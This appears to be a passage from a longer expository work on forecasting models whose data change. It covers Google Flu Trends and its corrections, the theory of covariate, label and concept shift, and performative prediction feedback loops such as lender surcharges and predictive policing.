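An even simpler alternative, with no parameters to fit, is to use the CDC's figure for last week as the estimate for this week. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) calls this the recency heuristic and compares it with every weekly Google estimate from March 2007 to August 2015. The heuristic's mean absolute error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google. It also had the smaller error in most weeks in each of the country's ten regions.

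Google's error was still 0.38 without the period before the September 2009 update, so on average that update brought no improvement. The main comparison gave the heuristic the CDC's final figures, which nobody had at the time. In a repeat using the first published figures, limited to the weeks that had them, the heuristic's error was 0.27 and Google's was 0.42.

The heuristic can't be updated until the CDC publishes its report on Friday, while Google updated its estimate daily. This gave Google a lead of a few days, much less than the two weeks it had promised at launch.

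Katsikopoulos and colleagues attribute the result to simplicity. A rule that uses only last week's figure cannot learn that flu comes in winter, and it is unaffected by people who search out of curiosity. Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, agrees that forecasters should test complex models against simple rules, but thinks the result is due to adaptability. Suppose the average share of flu visits is 2% in the training years, then jumps to 4% and stays there. Forecasts from a model fitted to the old average will be about two points too low every week until someone updates it. A forecast that repeats last week's figure will be two points too low only in the week of the jump, and right on average after that.

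Using last week's figure lets the forecast adapt, but it also carries over last week's random noise, which doubles the forecast's error variance. Castle also warns that the rule fails when an epidemic grows exponentially. If flu visits doubled every week, it would always estimate half the true number. Complex models can be built to adapt too, and she cites earlier work in which searches for "cough" and "high fever" helped to estimate flu visits. Her explanation, adaptability, fits the evidence better than simplicity does, because Google's first model was itself simple, with a single input and fixed coefficients.

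In *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, Ben Taieb and Taylor object that the comparison covers only one time series and few rival methods, and that it gives single numbers with no range of uncertainty. They prefer to combine forecasts from several models, so that overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. The complaint about a single series is a little harsh, given the regional results, but those all cover the same disease in the same country.

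Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, tried adding the recent trend to the rule:

estimate = last week + a × (last week − the week before)

With a = 0 this is the original heuristic, and with a = 1 it assumes that last week's rise or fall will continue in full. They tried every value of a from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the mean absolute error stayed between 0.172 and 0.198. Including the recent trend therefore helped only slightly, at least over eight years of mostly ordinary flu seasons. The exchange shows that Google's published estimates were worse than a very simple alternative, but it leaves open whether searches contain useful information that last week's figure lacks, because neither paper by Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested the two together.

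### Combining searches with official figures

Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, tested Google's estimates in combination with CDC figures. Each week from January 2010 to September 2013, they refitted two models on a sliding window of recent data, one using only CDC figures and the other also using Google's estimates. Adding Google's estimates cut the mean absolute error by 52.7% with a 4-week window, 21.3% with a 16-week window, and 16.0% with a 32-week window.

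The largest of these figures, 52.7%, seems to come mostly from the model without Google's estimates becoming much worse when it had only four weeks of data. The combined model's typical error was no smaller with four weeks than with 32. A gain of around a fifth is probably a fairer summary. Preis and Moat also used CDC figures as revised by December 2013, so a forecaster working at the time would have had less accurate data.

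Other researchers rebuilt the search model itself. *What Can Digital Disease Detection Learn* (2014) proposes a method that chooses its queries automatically and updates the model each week as new CDC figures arrive. *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs* (2015), by Lampos, Miller and colleagues, models the relation between searches and illness as a curve and adds a component based on past flu levels. The group, which included two members of Google's Flu Trends team, tested the method on five flu seasons. Both methods use recent official figures to adjust the next estimate, which the early versions of Flu Trends did not do.

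Kandula and Shaman give the most detailed account of what a correction could have done, using only data a forecaster would have had each week. Their inputs were Google's estimates for the current week and the previous three, and the CDC figures for the previous three weeks as they stood at the time. They fed these to a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and refitted it each week. Excluding 2012/13, the correction cut the mean squared error across the country and its ten regions by 44%, from 0.382 to 0.215. Because this measure squares the errors, the typical error fell by less, about a quarter.

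The correction helped far more in 2012/13. The paper's abstract reports an 80% reduction in mean squared error, but its table shows an 89% reduction, from 5.753 to 0.617. Either reduction would have cut the typical error from about 2.4 percentage points to around one point or less. A correction built from freely available software would have prevented most of the error that made Google Flu Trends notorious.

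Kandula and Shaman write that the corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's provisional figures, but their tables suggest otherwise. The provisional figures had the smaller error in four of the five seasons. In 2013/14, for example, their error was 0.083, compared with 0.221 for the corrected estimates. The corrected estimates were, however, more accurate than what appears to be a forecast made from provisional figures a week earlier. That is still useful, because officials would have had the corrected estimate about a week before the CDC's first figure.

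Adding the corrected estimates to official data also improved forecasts one to four weeks ahead, cutting their squared error from 0.761 to 0.605. Forecasts that used the uncorrected estimates were almost always worse than forecasts from official data alone when the 2012/13 season was included, and about equal when it was excluded.

The researchers had the advantage of knowing how Google had failed when they designed all these corrections. However, Kandula and Shaman report that their later search-based estimates had no large errors in 2017/18 and 2018/19, both seasons with large outbreaks. Recalibration also needs an official figure, so it would not have helped a town or country without flu surveillance, where an independent estimate would have been most valuable.

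### Search data since Flu Trends

Researchers who use Google's search data today face the same difficulty. Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025), in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, worked with Google Trends, a public service that shows how the popularity of a search changes over time. Google computes the figures from a sample of searches, so they differ from one day's download to the next. It also reports a zero when too few people in an area have searched for a term. In January 2022, Google changed how it collects the data, and the reported volumes were higher afterward, so researchers cannot directly compare them with earlier ones.

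Djorno and colleagues forecast flu hospital admissions one week ahead, for the United States and for each state, from October 2022 to April 2024. Their baseline used only past admissions. Adding raw search data raised the mean squared error by 54% nationally and 22% across the states. They then cleaned the search data by combining rare queries into groups large enough to avoid zeros, smoothing out noise using only past values, and removing long-term trends. With the cleaned data, the error was 58% below the baseline nationally and 24% below it across the states. Grouping the queries accounted for most of the national gain, reducing the error by 49% on its own.

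The state result is more reliable than the national one. It is based on 4,080 forecasts, and cleaned data helped in 88% of states. The national result is based on only 80 weeks, and the researchers' two statistical tests of it gave conflicting results. One found no significant difference in average error (p = 0.37), and the other found a barely significant difference (p = 0.044). The comparison between raw and cleaned data is also not perfectly even, because the researchers used a stricter cut-off to select raw queries than cleaned ones.

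The data changed again during the study. For a fixed set of 161 search terms, the share of zeros in Google's figures rose from 64% in a download on 11 February 2024 to 84% two weeks later, and stayed high. Djorno and colleagues suspect another change to Google's algorithm. A model that used the raw figures would have received very different inputs from one download to the next, probably for reasons unrelated to flu.

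## The theory of models whose data change

Google Flu Trends failed mainly because of concept shift. Statisticians have a general theory of distribution shift, which in its simplest form ignores feedback loops. Much of the theory concerns an organisation that has old cases with known outcomes and new cases with unknown outcomes, and wants a model that works on the new ones.

### Three kinds of shift

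Take a clinic that predicts pneumonia from a single input, whether the patient has a cough. Call the input x and the outcome y. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the share of patients with each combination, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) splits it into factors in two equivalent ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

The bar means "given". In the clinic's training data, 20% of patients cough and 40% of those have pneumonia, so 8% of all patients have both. Equivalently, 10% of patients have pneumonia and 80% of those cough, which also gives 8%.

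Under covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. Under label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. Under concept shift, P(y | x) changes. Label shift normally changes P(y | x) as well, so *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* uses "concept shift" only when P(x | y) changes too. The table gives an invented example of each, per 1,000 patients.

| | Cough, pneumonia | Cough, no pneumonia | No cough, pneumonia | No cough, no pneumonia | Pneumonia rate among coughing patients |
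|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 80 | 120 | 20 | 780 | 40% |
| Covariate shift | 160 | 240 | 15 | 585 | 40% |
| Label shift | 200 | 100 | 50 | 650 | 67% |
| Concept shift | 40 | 160 | 20 | 780 | 20% |

The covariate shift happens because the clinic starts giving coughing patients priority for appointments. Twice as many of its patients now cough, but a coughing patient is as likely to have pneumonia as before. The label shift comes from an outbreak that raises the pneumonia rate from 10% to 25%. As before, 80% of pneumonia patients and about 13% of other patients cough. In the last row, a vaccine has halved pneumonia among coughing patients, while a harmless virus keeps the number of coughing patients at 200.

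A predictor fitted to the training data gives every coughing patient a 40% chance of pneumonia. This estimate is still right after the change in appointments, far too low during the outbreak, and twice the true figure after the vaccine.

### Weighting the old cases

The standard correction for covariate shift is importance weighting, in which each training case counts in proportion to how much more common its inputs have become:

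w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

Coughing patients went from 20% to 40% of the total, so their records get a weight of 2. The other records get 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Multiplying the first row of the table by these weights gives 160, 240, 15 and 585, which matches the second row. The clinic only has to count how many patients now cough, and needs no new diagnoses. With many inputs, it would have to estimate the ratio. *Lecture 3* (Feng and Tian, 2024), a set of slides on covariate shift, describes several ways to do so from unlabelled cases.

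Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that when P(y | x) stays the same and there is enough data, weighting helps only if the model cannot express the true relation. If the clinic's model can give coughing and non-coughing patients separate estimates, it learns 40% and 2.5%, which are both still correct, and weighting gains nothing. If it must give everyone the same estimate, the best single figure was 10% in the old data and is 17.5% in the new, and only the weighted records lead to 17.5%. Most real models are somewhere between these two cases.

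*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) supports training on old records without adjusting the data when the model is correctly specified. In Feng and Tian's summary, the extra error on new cases shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of old cases. The rate also depends on how much information the old inputs provide about the parts of the model that matter for the new ones.

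Weighting fails when some new cases have no counterpart in the old data. If the clinic trained its model on adults and now sees children, P_old is zero for a child and the formula divides by zero. No weighting of adult records can produce information about children. Feng and Tian call this problem "not fixable in general". According to *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023), it does not arise if every input that can occur in use was possible in training. The problem is easy to miss because the model still gives an estimate for each child.

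Rare cases cause a milder version of this problem. Suppose 10 of 1,000 training records are for children, but half the new patients are children. Each child's record then gets a weight of 50, and the ten records carry half the total weight. The weighted average is about as noisy as a plain average of 40 records. *Stratified Learning* (2021) reviews work showing that weighting can reduce bias while greatly increasing variance, and that the variance may rise sharply as the number of inputs grows. One remedy is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of ½, the children's share of the weight falls from half to about 9%, which reduces the noise but brings back much of the bias.

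### Re-estimating how common the outcome is

Label shift needs a different correction, because the clinic has to find out how common pneumonia has become without diagnosing anyone. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. In January it flags 5% of them. The true rate is probably not 5%, because the model learned how often to expect pneumonia at a time when the disease was rare.

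Their method uses the model's known error rates. Suppose the clinic's model flags every patient who coughs. In training it flagged 80% of pneumonia patients and 13.3% of the others, and under label shift these two rates stay the same. If π is the new pneumonia rate, then

share flagged = 0.8 × π + 0.133 × (1 − π)

During the outbreak the model flags 30% of patients, and solving for π gives 25%, the true rate. The clinic then weights its old pneumonia records by 0.25/0.10 = 2.5 and the other records by 0.75/0.90 = 0.83. The model refitted to the weighted records gives coughing patients a 67% chance of pneumonia, which is also correct.

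This works as long as the model flags people with and without pneumonia at different rates and the training data include both groups. The model need not be accurate or well calibrated, though a poor model makes the estimate of π less certain. An error of one percentage point in the share flagged moves the estimate by 1.5 points when the rates are 80% and 13.3%, but by 20 points when they are 50% and 45%.

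### What unlabelled cases can't reveal

Both corrections depend on knowing which kind of shift has occurred. Suppose the clinic knows only that 40% of its patients now cough. If this is covariate shift, 17.5% of them have pneumonia. If it is label shift, the equation above gives 40%. The cough rate fits both explanations equally well. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) makes the same point for a general class of problems, in which data alone cannot distinguish the two. But unlabelled cases can sometimes rule out label shift as the only cause. If 90% of patients coughed, label shift alone could not explain this, because even pneumonia patients cough only 80% of the time.

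Knowing the direction of causation helps with the choice. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) connected it to the kinds of shift. Covariate shift is the natural assumption when the inputs cause the outcome, and label shift is the natural assumption when the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. This guide can mislead. Pneumonia causes coughing, yet the clinic's new appointment rule produced covariate shift because it selected patients by their cough.

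Real changes can combine covariate shift and label shift. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, writes that these two assumptions are popular partly because they are easy to compute with, and that critics find either one alone insufficient for common tasks. He studies a broader assumption that covers both, in which a record's weight is the product of one factor for its inputs and another for its outcome.

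Concept shift is even harder to detect. In the last row of the table, 20% of patients cough, as in training, so a clinic that monitored only coughs would see no change. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives an extreme case in which every yes becomes a no while the inputs stay the same.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) constructed a pair of problems in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. Each case has one input, a number between 0 and 1. The old cases are spread evenly over this range. With one choice of the paper's parameter, their label is 1 everywhere except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. The model must predict 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. The best cut-off for the old data is 0.7, which is wrong only for the 10% of cases above 0.9.

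All the new cases lie above 0.9. Importance weighting therefore ignores the rest of the old data, moves the cut-off to 1, and predicts 1 for every new case. This cuts the error from 100% to zero if the labels above 0.9 are unchanged, but raises it from zero to 100% if they have flipped to 0. The old records and the unlabelled new inputs are identical in both situations, so no algorithm could use them to determine whether to apply the weights.

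A few new labels would help a great deal. If the clinic tested 50 coughing patients after the vaccine, it would expect 20 cases of pneumonia under the old relation but would typically find about 10. If the old relation still held, a count that low would occur by chance less than once in 200 such samples.

### A limit on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a model's error on new cases. With S for the source of the old cases, T for the target where the model will be used, and h for the model, it has the form

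ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + c + λ

The first term on the right, ε_S(h), is the model's error rate on old cases. The divergence d measures how well models of the type in use can distinguish old inputs from new ones. Half of it, ½d, is the largest difference, over all pairs of such models, between how often the two disagree on old cases and how often they disagree on new ones. Measuring this requires no labels. The allowance c accounts for estimating the divergence from a finite sample. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of old and new error rates that any single model of this type could achieve. If λ is large, no model of this type does well on both old and new cases, and learning from the old ones is unlikely to help.

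To calculate the limit for the outbreak, suppose the clinic's model flags nobody, which gives it an error rate of 10% on the old patients. The only other rules are to flag everyone, only those who cough, or only those who don't. The share of patients who cough has risen from 20% to 30%, so ½d is 10 percentage points. The best rule for the two periods together is to flag those who cough, which is wrong for 14% of old patients and 15% of new ones, so λ is 29%. Without c, the limit is 10 + 10 + 29 = 49%, while the model's actual error in the outbreak is 25%.

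The limit holds, but it is loose. The two terms the clinic could have measured add up to only 20%, which is less than the true error, so a limit without λ would have been too low. To measure λ directly, the clinic would need diagnoses for the new patients, and with enough of those it could count the model's mistakes instead. Users of the theorem therefore usually assume that λ is small. This assumption is reasonable for spam filters, since people mostly agree on what spam is, but it amounts to assuming that no serious concept shift has occurred.

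The allowance c can also be too large to be useful. For models with a VC dimension of 100 (a measure of how flexible they are) and 10,000 unlabelled cases from each domain, c is about 1.8, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining what can go wrong than for calculating a limit on the error.

A better algorithm would still need these conditions. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved that covariate shift does not guarantee success when combined with only a small divergence or only a small λ. For any method that uses no new labels, they could construct a problem on which its error would be at least 50%, at least half the time. One of their examples places old cases at odd points along a line, all labelled 0, and new cases at the even points between them, all labelled 1. The two sets of inputs are almost indistinguishable, and covariate shift holds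 trivially because no input occurs in both. A model that learned to predict 0 would be wrong on every new case.

If some new cases are labelled, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues recommend minimising a weighted mix of the errors on old and new cases. The best mix depends on the divergence between the old and new data and on the number of cases of each kind. On a real sentiment classification task, such mixes did better than using either set alone or weighting every case equally.

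### Misleading correlates

Some features predict an outcome only because the two share a cause. Suppose a hospital trains a model to recognise pneumonia from X-rays, and half the patients in the training data have it. A shadow on the lung appears in 80% of the pneumonia patients and 20% of the others. The hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for patients too ill to leave their beds, who are more likely to have pneumonia. As a result, 90% of the images of pneumonia patients come from the portable machine, compared with 10% of the images of other patients. The machine leaves a recognisable mark on its images.

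Suppose also that the shadow and the mark are unrelated among patients with the same diagnosis. A shadow then multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 4, and its absence divides them by 4. The mark multiplies them by 9. For a patient with a mark but no shadow, the odds are 9/4, or a 69% chance of pneumonia. The model therefore follows the mark whenever the two conflict, and it is right 90% of the time. A model that used only the shadow would be right 80% of the time, so the model that relies on the machine would score higher on a held-out test from the same hospital.

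Then the hospital buys portable machines for every ward. All images now carry the mark, so the model diagnoses everyone with pneumonia and its accuracy falls to 50%. If another hospital used portable machines mainly to screen healthy people, reversing the percentages, the model's accuracy there would be 10%. Diagnosing from the shadow would still be 80% accurate at both hospitals. Season can mislead a model in the same way the machine does, as it did with the Google flu queries that tracked winter.

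### Causal and invariant features

One remedy is to use only features whose relation to the outcome will last. If a model uses the direct causes of an outcome, and the process by which they produce it stays the same, changes elsewhere should not affect the model. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) sets out the formal version, in which a model based on the true causes has the lowest worst-case error over all the changes, however large, that outside interventions could make to the features. This requires the data to include every direct cause and the new domain to differ only through such interventions, with the process that generates the outcome left intact.

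Researchers rarely know all the causes, so they also look for features whose relation to the outcome is the same in several settings. Suppose a second hospital took portable X-rays of 70% of its pneumonia patients and 30% of the others. There the mark multiplies the odds of pneumonia by only 2.3, while the shadow still multiplies them by 4. A method that compared the two hospitals would keep the shadow and drop the mark. The shadow is invariant even though it is an effect of pneumonia. Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM), a method from 2019, extends the idea to images and other complex data. It aims to summarise the input so that the same final rule is best in every training setting.

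IRM may still find the wrong summary. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses IRM with unlimited data from each setting. In the linear case, IRM finds the right features only if there are more training settings than misleading features, so ten misleading features would require at least eleven hospitals. With fewer settings, some model that uses only misleading features has a lower training error than the best invariant model. A non-linear model can look almost identical to the ideal one on the training settings, yet behave like an ordinary model once the data differ enough, and have an accuracy near zero when the misleading relations reverse. The paper finds the same faults in several proposed replacements for IRM. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds that several models can be invariant at once, and the one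 that does best in training may do badly elsewhere.

Even the right causal features may predict poorly. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, use a simple formula to show when they are worth having. A one-feature version of it is

y = x + s × r + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r is another feature, and s, the strength of r's relation to the outcome, is 1 in training. If x, r and the noise are independent and each has a variance of 1, a model that uses both features has an average squared error of 1 in training, and one that uses only x has an error of 2. If s changes to −1, the errors become 5 and 2. In general they are 1 + (1 − s)² and 1 + s², which are equal at s = 0.5. Using r therefore reduces the error unless its relation to the outcome loses at least half its strength.

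In Nastl and Hardt's tests on real data, models that used every available feature did better. Machlanski and colleagues reply that many of the features labelled "causal" in those tests had changed the most, so the theory's assumptions did not hold. They are probably right, but their reply makes the theory less useful as advice. If we can learn that a feature was stable only by checking it against new outcomes, calling it causal beforehand has not helped much. Deciding which features are causal is also often difficult. Obesity can contribute to diabetes, for example, but treating diabetes with insulin can cause weight gain.

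A few labels from the new domain can help choose among candidate models. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) discusses skin cancer in two populations with different skin tones. One symptom changes its appearance with skin tone, and another may or may not. A model that uses only the causes of the cancer is safe, but one that also uses the second symptom could be better if its appearance is the same in both populations.

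Kostin and colleagues prove that, for linear models, the number of new labels needed to make such a choice grows in proportion to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in squared error between the candidates. If Δ is 0.01, the choice takes about 100 labels, ignoring constants, while a naive comparison on held-out cases might take 1/Δ², or 10,000. They also prove that no algorithm can reliably benefit from having the candidates when there are too few labels to tell them apart. Large shifts tend to increase Δ, so causal knowledge is most useful when the world has changed a lot.

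### How much of the past to use

When data change gradually, an organisation has to decide how far back its training data should go. A long window averages out random error, and a short one avoids outdated cases. Suppose a lender's true default rate rises by 0.2 percentage points a month, and each month's observed rate misses the true one by about 2 points at random. The lender estimates the current rate by averaging the last r months. The average month in that window is (r − 1)/2 months old, so

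expected squared error = 2²/r + (0.2 × (r − 1)/2)²

The first part comes from random error and the second from outdated data. The table gives the size of each in percentage points, before squaring. The last column is the square root of the whole expression.

| Months averaged | Random error | Error from outdated data | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 1.17 |
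| 6 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 12 | 0.58 | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| 24 | 0.41 | 2.30 | 2.34 |

Six months is the best choice, and two years of data give a worse estimate than the latest month alone.

The same trade-off applies to whole models. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) describes the standard result for yes-or-no predictions. When a model is trained on the r most recent cases, its random error is proportional to √(ν/r), where ν measures the flexibility of the model type. The error from drift is proportional to rΔ, where Δ is the most the data can change per step. The best window is proportional to (ν/Δ²)^(1/3), and the resulting error to (νΔ)^(1/3). If the world changes eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long and the error doubles. More flexible models need longer windows, so they are more exposed to old data.

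These formulas require the speed of the drift, which is rarely known. Mazzetto and Upfal's method avoids estimating it. The method starts with the most recent case and keeps doubling the window, as long as the results from the last r cases and the last 2r cases differ by no more than random error could explain. When the difference gets too large, it stops and uses the shorter window. They prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of the error the best window would give. The constant isn't small, because the proof multiplies the allowance for random error by 21. The guarantee is therefore more useful for understanding how the error grows than for predicting its size in any one application. The proof also assumes that the cases are independent, which loans in a recession are not, since many borrowers lose their jobs for the same reason.

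When data change suddenly, the training window should start just after the change. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) looks for the longest recent period with no significant sign of a shift. Past data can also be weighted instead of cut off at one point. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) develops weights that range from treating all past data equally, through discounting older data gradually, to using only the latest.

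A record's age is a poor guide to its relevance when the data are seasonal. For a flu forecaster in December, last January's records may be more useful than those from July, but a six-month training window would keep July's records and discard January's.

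## The theory of models that change their own data

In the examples so far, the data changed for outside reasons, such as a recession or a new virus. But a lender that charges risky borrowers more affects how many of them default, and then trains its next model on those defaults. Economists worked on this problem decades before computer scientists did.

### The Lucas critique

Economists in the 1970s compared policies by fitting equations to past data and simulating the economy under each policy. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such simulations "can, in principle, provide no useful information" about what a new policy would do, even if the same equations forecast well. The equations summarise how households and firms behave, and that behaviour depends on their expectations. A new policy changes those expectations, so it also changes the equations.

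One of his examples is household spending. In a theory he takes from Milton Friedman, people spend a fixed share k of their permanent income, the steady income they expect over the long run, and save most of any temporary gain. An economist who sees only total income will find that each extra dollar of income goes with extra spending of

k × V_P / (V_P + V_T)

Here V_P and V_T are the variances of permanent and temporary income, which measure how much each varies. If k is 0.9 and V_P is three times V_T, the economist finds that spending rises by 67.5 cents per dollar. A government that paid a one-off rebate and expected households to spend 67.5 cents of each dollar would be badly wrong, because in this theory they would save nearly all of it. If the government kept paying unpredictable rebates until V_T was as large as V_P, an economist who repeated the study would find 45 cents per dollar,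 even though the old estimate was correct under the old policy.

Lucas also explained why the models of his day still forecast well. When an equation's errors ran in one direction for several periods, forecasters shifted its intercept by the average error. Similar recalibration would have fixed Google Flu Trends. This works for the next quarter because people usually adapt slowly, but it doesn't help in judging an untried policy. A lender that starts using a new model is also changing its policy, so a good record under the old policy is weak evidence about what will happen next.

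### Can a published prediction be right?

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the problem back further, to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true.

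Suppose a graph has the prediction on the horizontal axis and the outcome it causes on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 1. The line relating them runs from the left edge to the right edge. If it has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal, where the outcome equals the prediction. This shows that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find it.

### Retraining on the model's own effects

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought the problem into machine learning and introduced the term "performative prediction". They asked what happens when an organisation simply keeps retraining its model.

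Suppose a lender estimates one default rate for all its borrowers and adds a surcharge to match. Without a surcharge, 2% of borrowers default. Each percentage point in the estimate raises the surcharge enough to push another half a percent of them into default:

next default rate = 2 + 0.5 × estimate

The lender's first records come from loans without a surcharge, so its first estimate is 2%. The surcharge raises the default rate to 3%. The lender retrains and estimates 3%, and the default rate rises to 3.5%. Later estimates are 3.5%, 3.75% and so on towards 4%, and each retraining halves the remaining distance. At 4% the estimate stops changing, because 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.

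With a coefficient of 1.5 instead of 0.5, the estimates are 2, 5, 9.5 and 16.25, and keep rising until something outside the formula stops them. With a coefficient of −1, where a high estimate lowers the outcome, the estimates alternate between 2 and 0 forever.

The general theory writes θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that define it, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that follows once the organisation uses that model. D is called the distribution map. For the lender, θ is its estimate and D(θ) is the resulting mix of repaid and defaulted loans. The performative risk is a model's average loss on the data it brings about:

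PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Z is a case, ℓ is the loss and E is the average. The parameters θ appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the cases. Retraining doesn't account for their effect on the cases. If the current model is θₜ, retraining chooses the θₜ₊₁ with the smallest average loss on cases from D(θₜ). A model θ is a stable point if retraining on D(θ) returns the same θ, as it does for the lender at 4%.

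Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity ε is the most the data can move per unit of change in the parameters. This movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the cases must shift to turn one distribution into the other. β is the most the slope of the loss can change per unit of change in a case, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as the parameters vary. After k retrainings, the distance to the stable point is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the starting distance. With the squared loss, β and γ are both 2, so the condition for convergence is ε < 1, which the lender's ε of 0.5 meets.

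None of the conditions can simply be dropped. For example, if the loss is linear, retraining can oscillate forever, however weak the feedback is.

Cut-offs can also keep a model's estimates from settling. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. Suppose a school helps every student whose estimated risk of failing is at least 50%, the help always works, and the students always fail without it. Then no estimate is stable when the model is retrained. If the model estimates a risk of 100%, everyone gets help and passes, so the retrained model estimates 0%. Nobody then gets help, everyone fails, and the next estimate is 100% again.

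According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), stable points may not exist when an organisation acts on predictions using a cut-off, as many do. The jump is usually smaller than in the school example, because a small change in a real model moves only some people across the cut-off. Even when a stable point is guaranteed to exist, finding one can be computationally intractable if the feedback is strong.

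The same paper reports that choosing at random among the models produced by a "no-regret" algorithm gets round this problem. Such an algorithm's average loss ends up close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The school could use an algorithm of this kind by averaging all past outcomes. Its estimates would hover around 50%, and about half of the year groups would get help. The estimates would be right on average, but half the students would still fail, even though they would all have passed if the school had helped everyone.

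### A stable model can be a bad one

The lender's stable estimate of 4% is correct, since 4% of borrowers default. Its average squared loss is 0.0384. If the lender had estimated 0% and charged no surcharge, 2% would have defaulted and the average squared loss would have been 0.02. That estimate would have been two percentage points too low, but its loss would have been about half as large because outcomes vary less when defaults are rarer.

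The lender would not discover this by retraining, because on the loans it made at 4%, an estimate of 0% has a loss of 0.04 and looks slightly worse than the current model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. They distinguish two ways an organisation can approach it. It can learn, by fitting current conditions better, or steer, by moving people towards outcomes that are easier to predict.

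Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable points and optima are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in a case. For the lender, L is 1, so the limit is 50 percentage points. The true gap is 4 points, so the limit is too loose to be of much practical use.

A stable point can even be the worst possible choice. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proved that this can happen even when the conditions for convergence hold. Suppose a video site promotes each video in proportion to the share of visitors it expects to watch:

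share who watch = 0.1 + 0.8 × estimate

Retraining settles at an estimate of 50%, where the squared loss is 0.25, higher than for any other estimate. If the site estimated 0% and hid the video, 10% of visitors would watch it. If it estimated 100% and promoted the video fully, 90% would watch it. The loss is 0.1 in both cases. The site could therefore improve its predictions by making every video either a flop or a hit, whatever its visitors would have preferred. The "optimal" model is only the one whose predictions have the smallest error. It happened to suit the borrowers in the lender's case, but the definition doesn't guarantee that.

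### Outcomes that nobody records

A feedback loop can mislead a model without changing anyone's behaviour. Selective labels misled the lender that refused a whole district after ten unlucky loans, but a loop can also mislead a model without bad luck.

Suppose 100 applicants have identical files. A loan officer interviews them and approves the 50 who seem most reliable, of whom four default. Ten of the other 50 would have defaulted, but nobody finds out because they get no loans. A model trained on the files and outcomes of the approved applicants estimates a default risk of 8%. If the lender then drops the interviews and approves everyone with the same file, 14% default.

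Pagan and colleagues point out that employers learn only about the people they hire, and police record incidents in the places they patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) works out the consequences for the police using an urn model, a standard tool in probability theory.

The urn contains a ball for every recorded incident, say six red balls for district A and four black ones for district B. Each morning the police draw a ball at random, put it back, and send their only officer to that district. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. In this example, the two districts have equal crime, so the officer is equally likely to discover a crime in either.

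The first discovery is in A with probability 0.6, which makes A's share of the balls 7/11. Otherwise A's share becomes 6/11. On average it is

0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6

The same calculation applies at every later step, so A's expected share stays at 60% and on average the old imbalance persists. Assigning officers to districts by coin toss would eventually have shown that the rates were equal.

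In any single run, the share drifts away from 60% and settles at a random value. That value follows a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 4, which has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. B, the district that started with fewer records, has about a one in four chance of ending up with more patrols. If the urn had started with 600 and 400 balls, the standard deviation would be only 1.5 points, so the initial error is more likely to persist when the record is longer.

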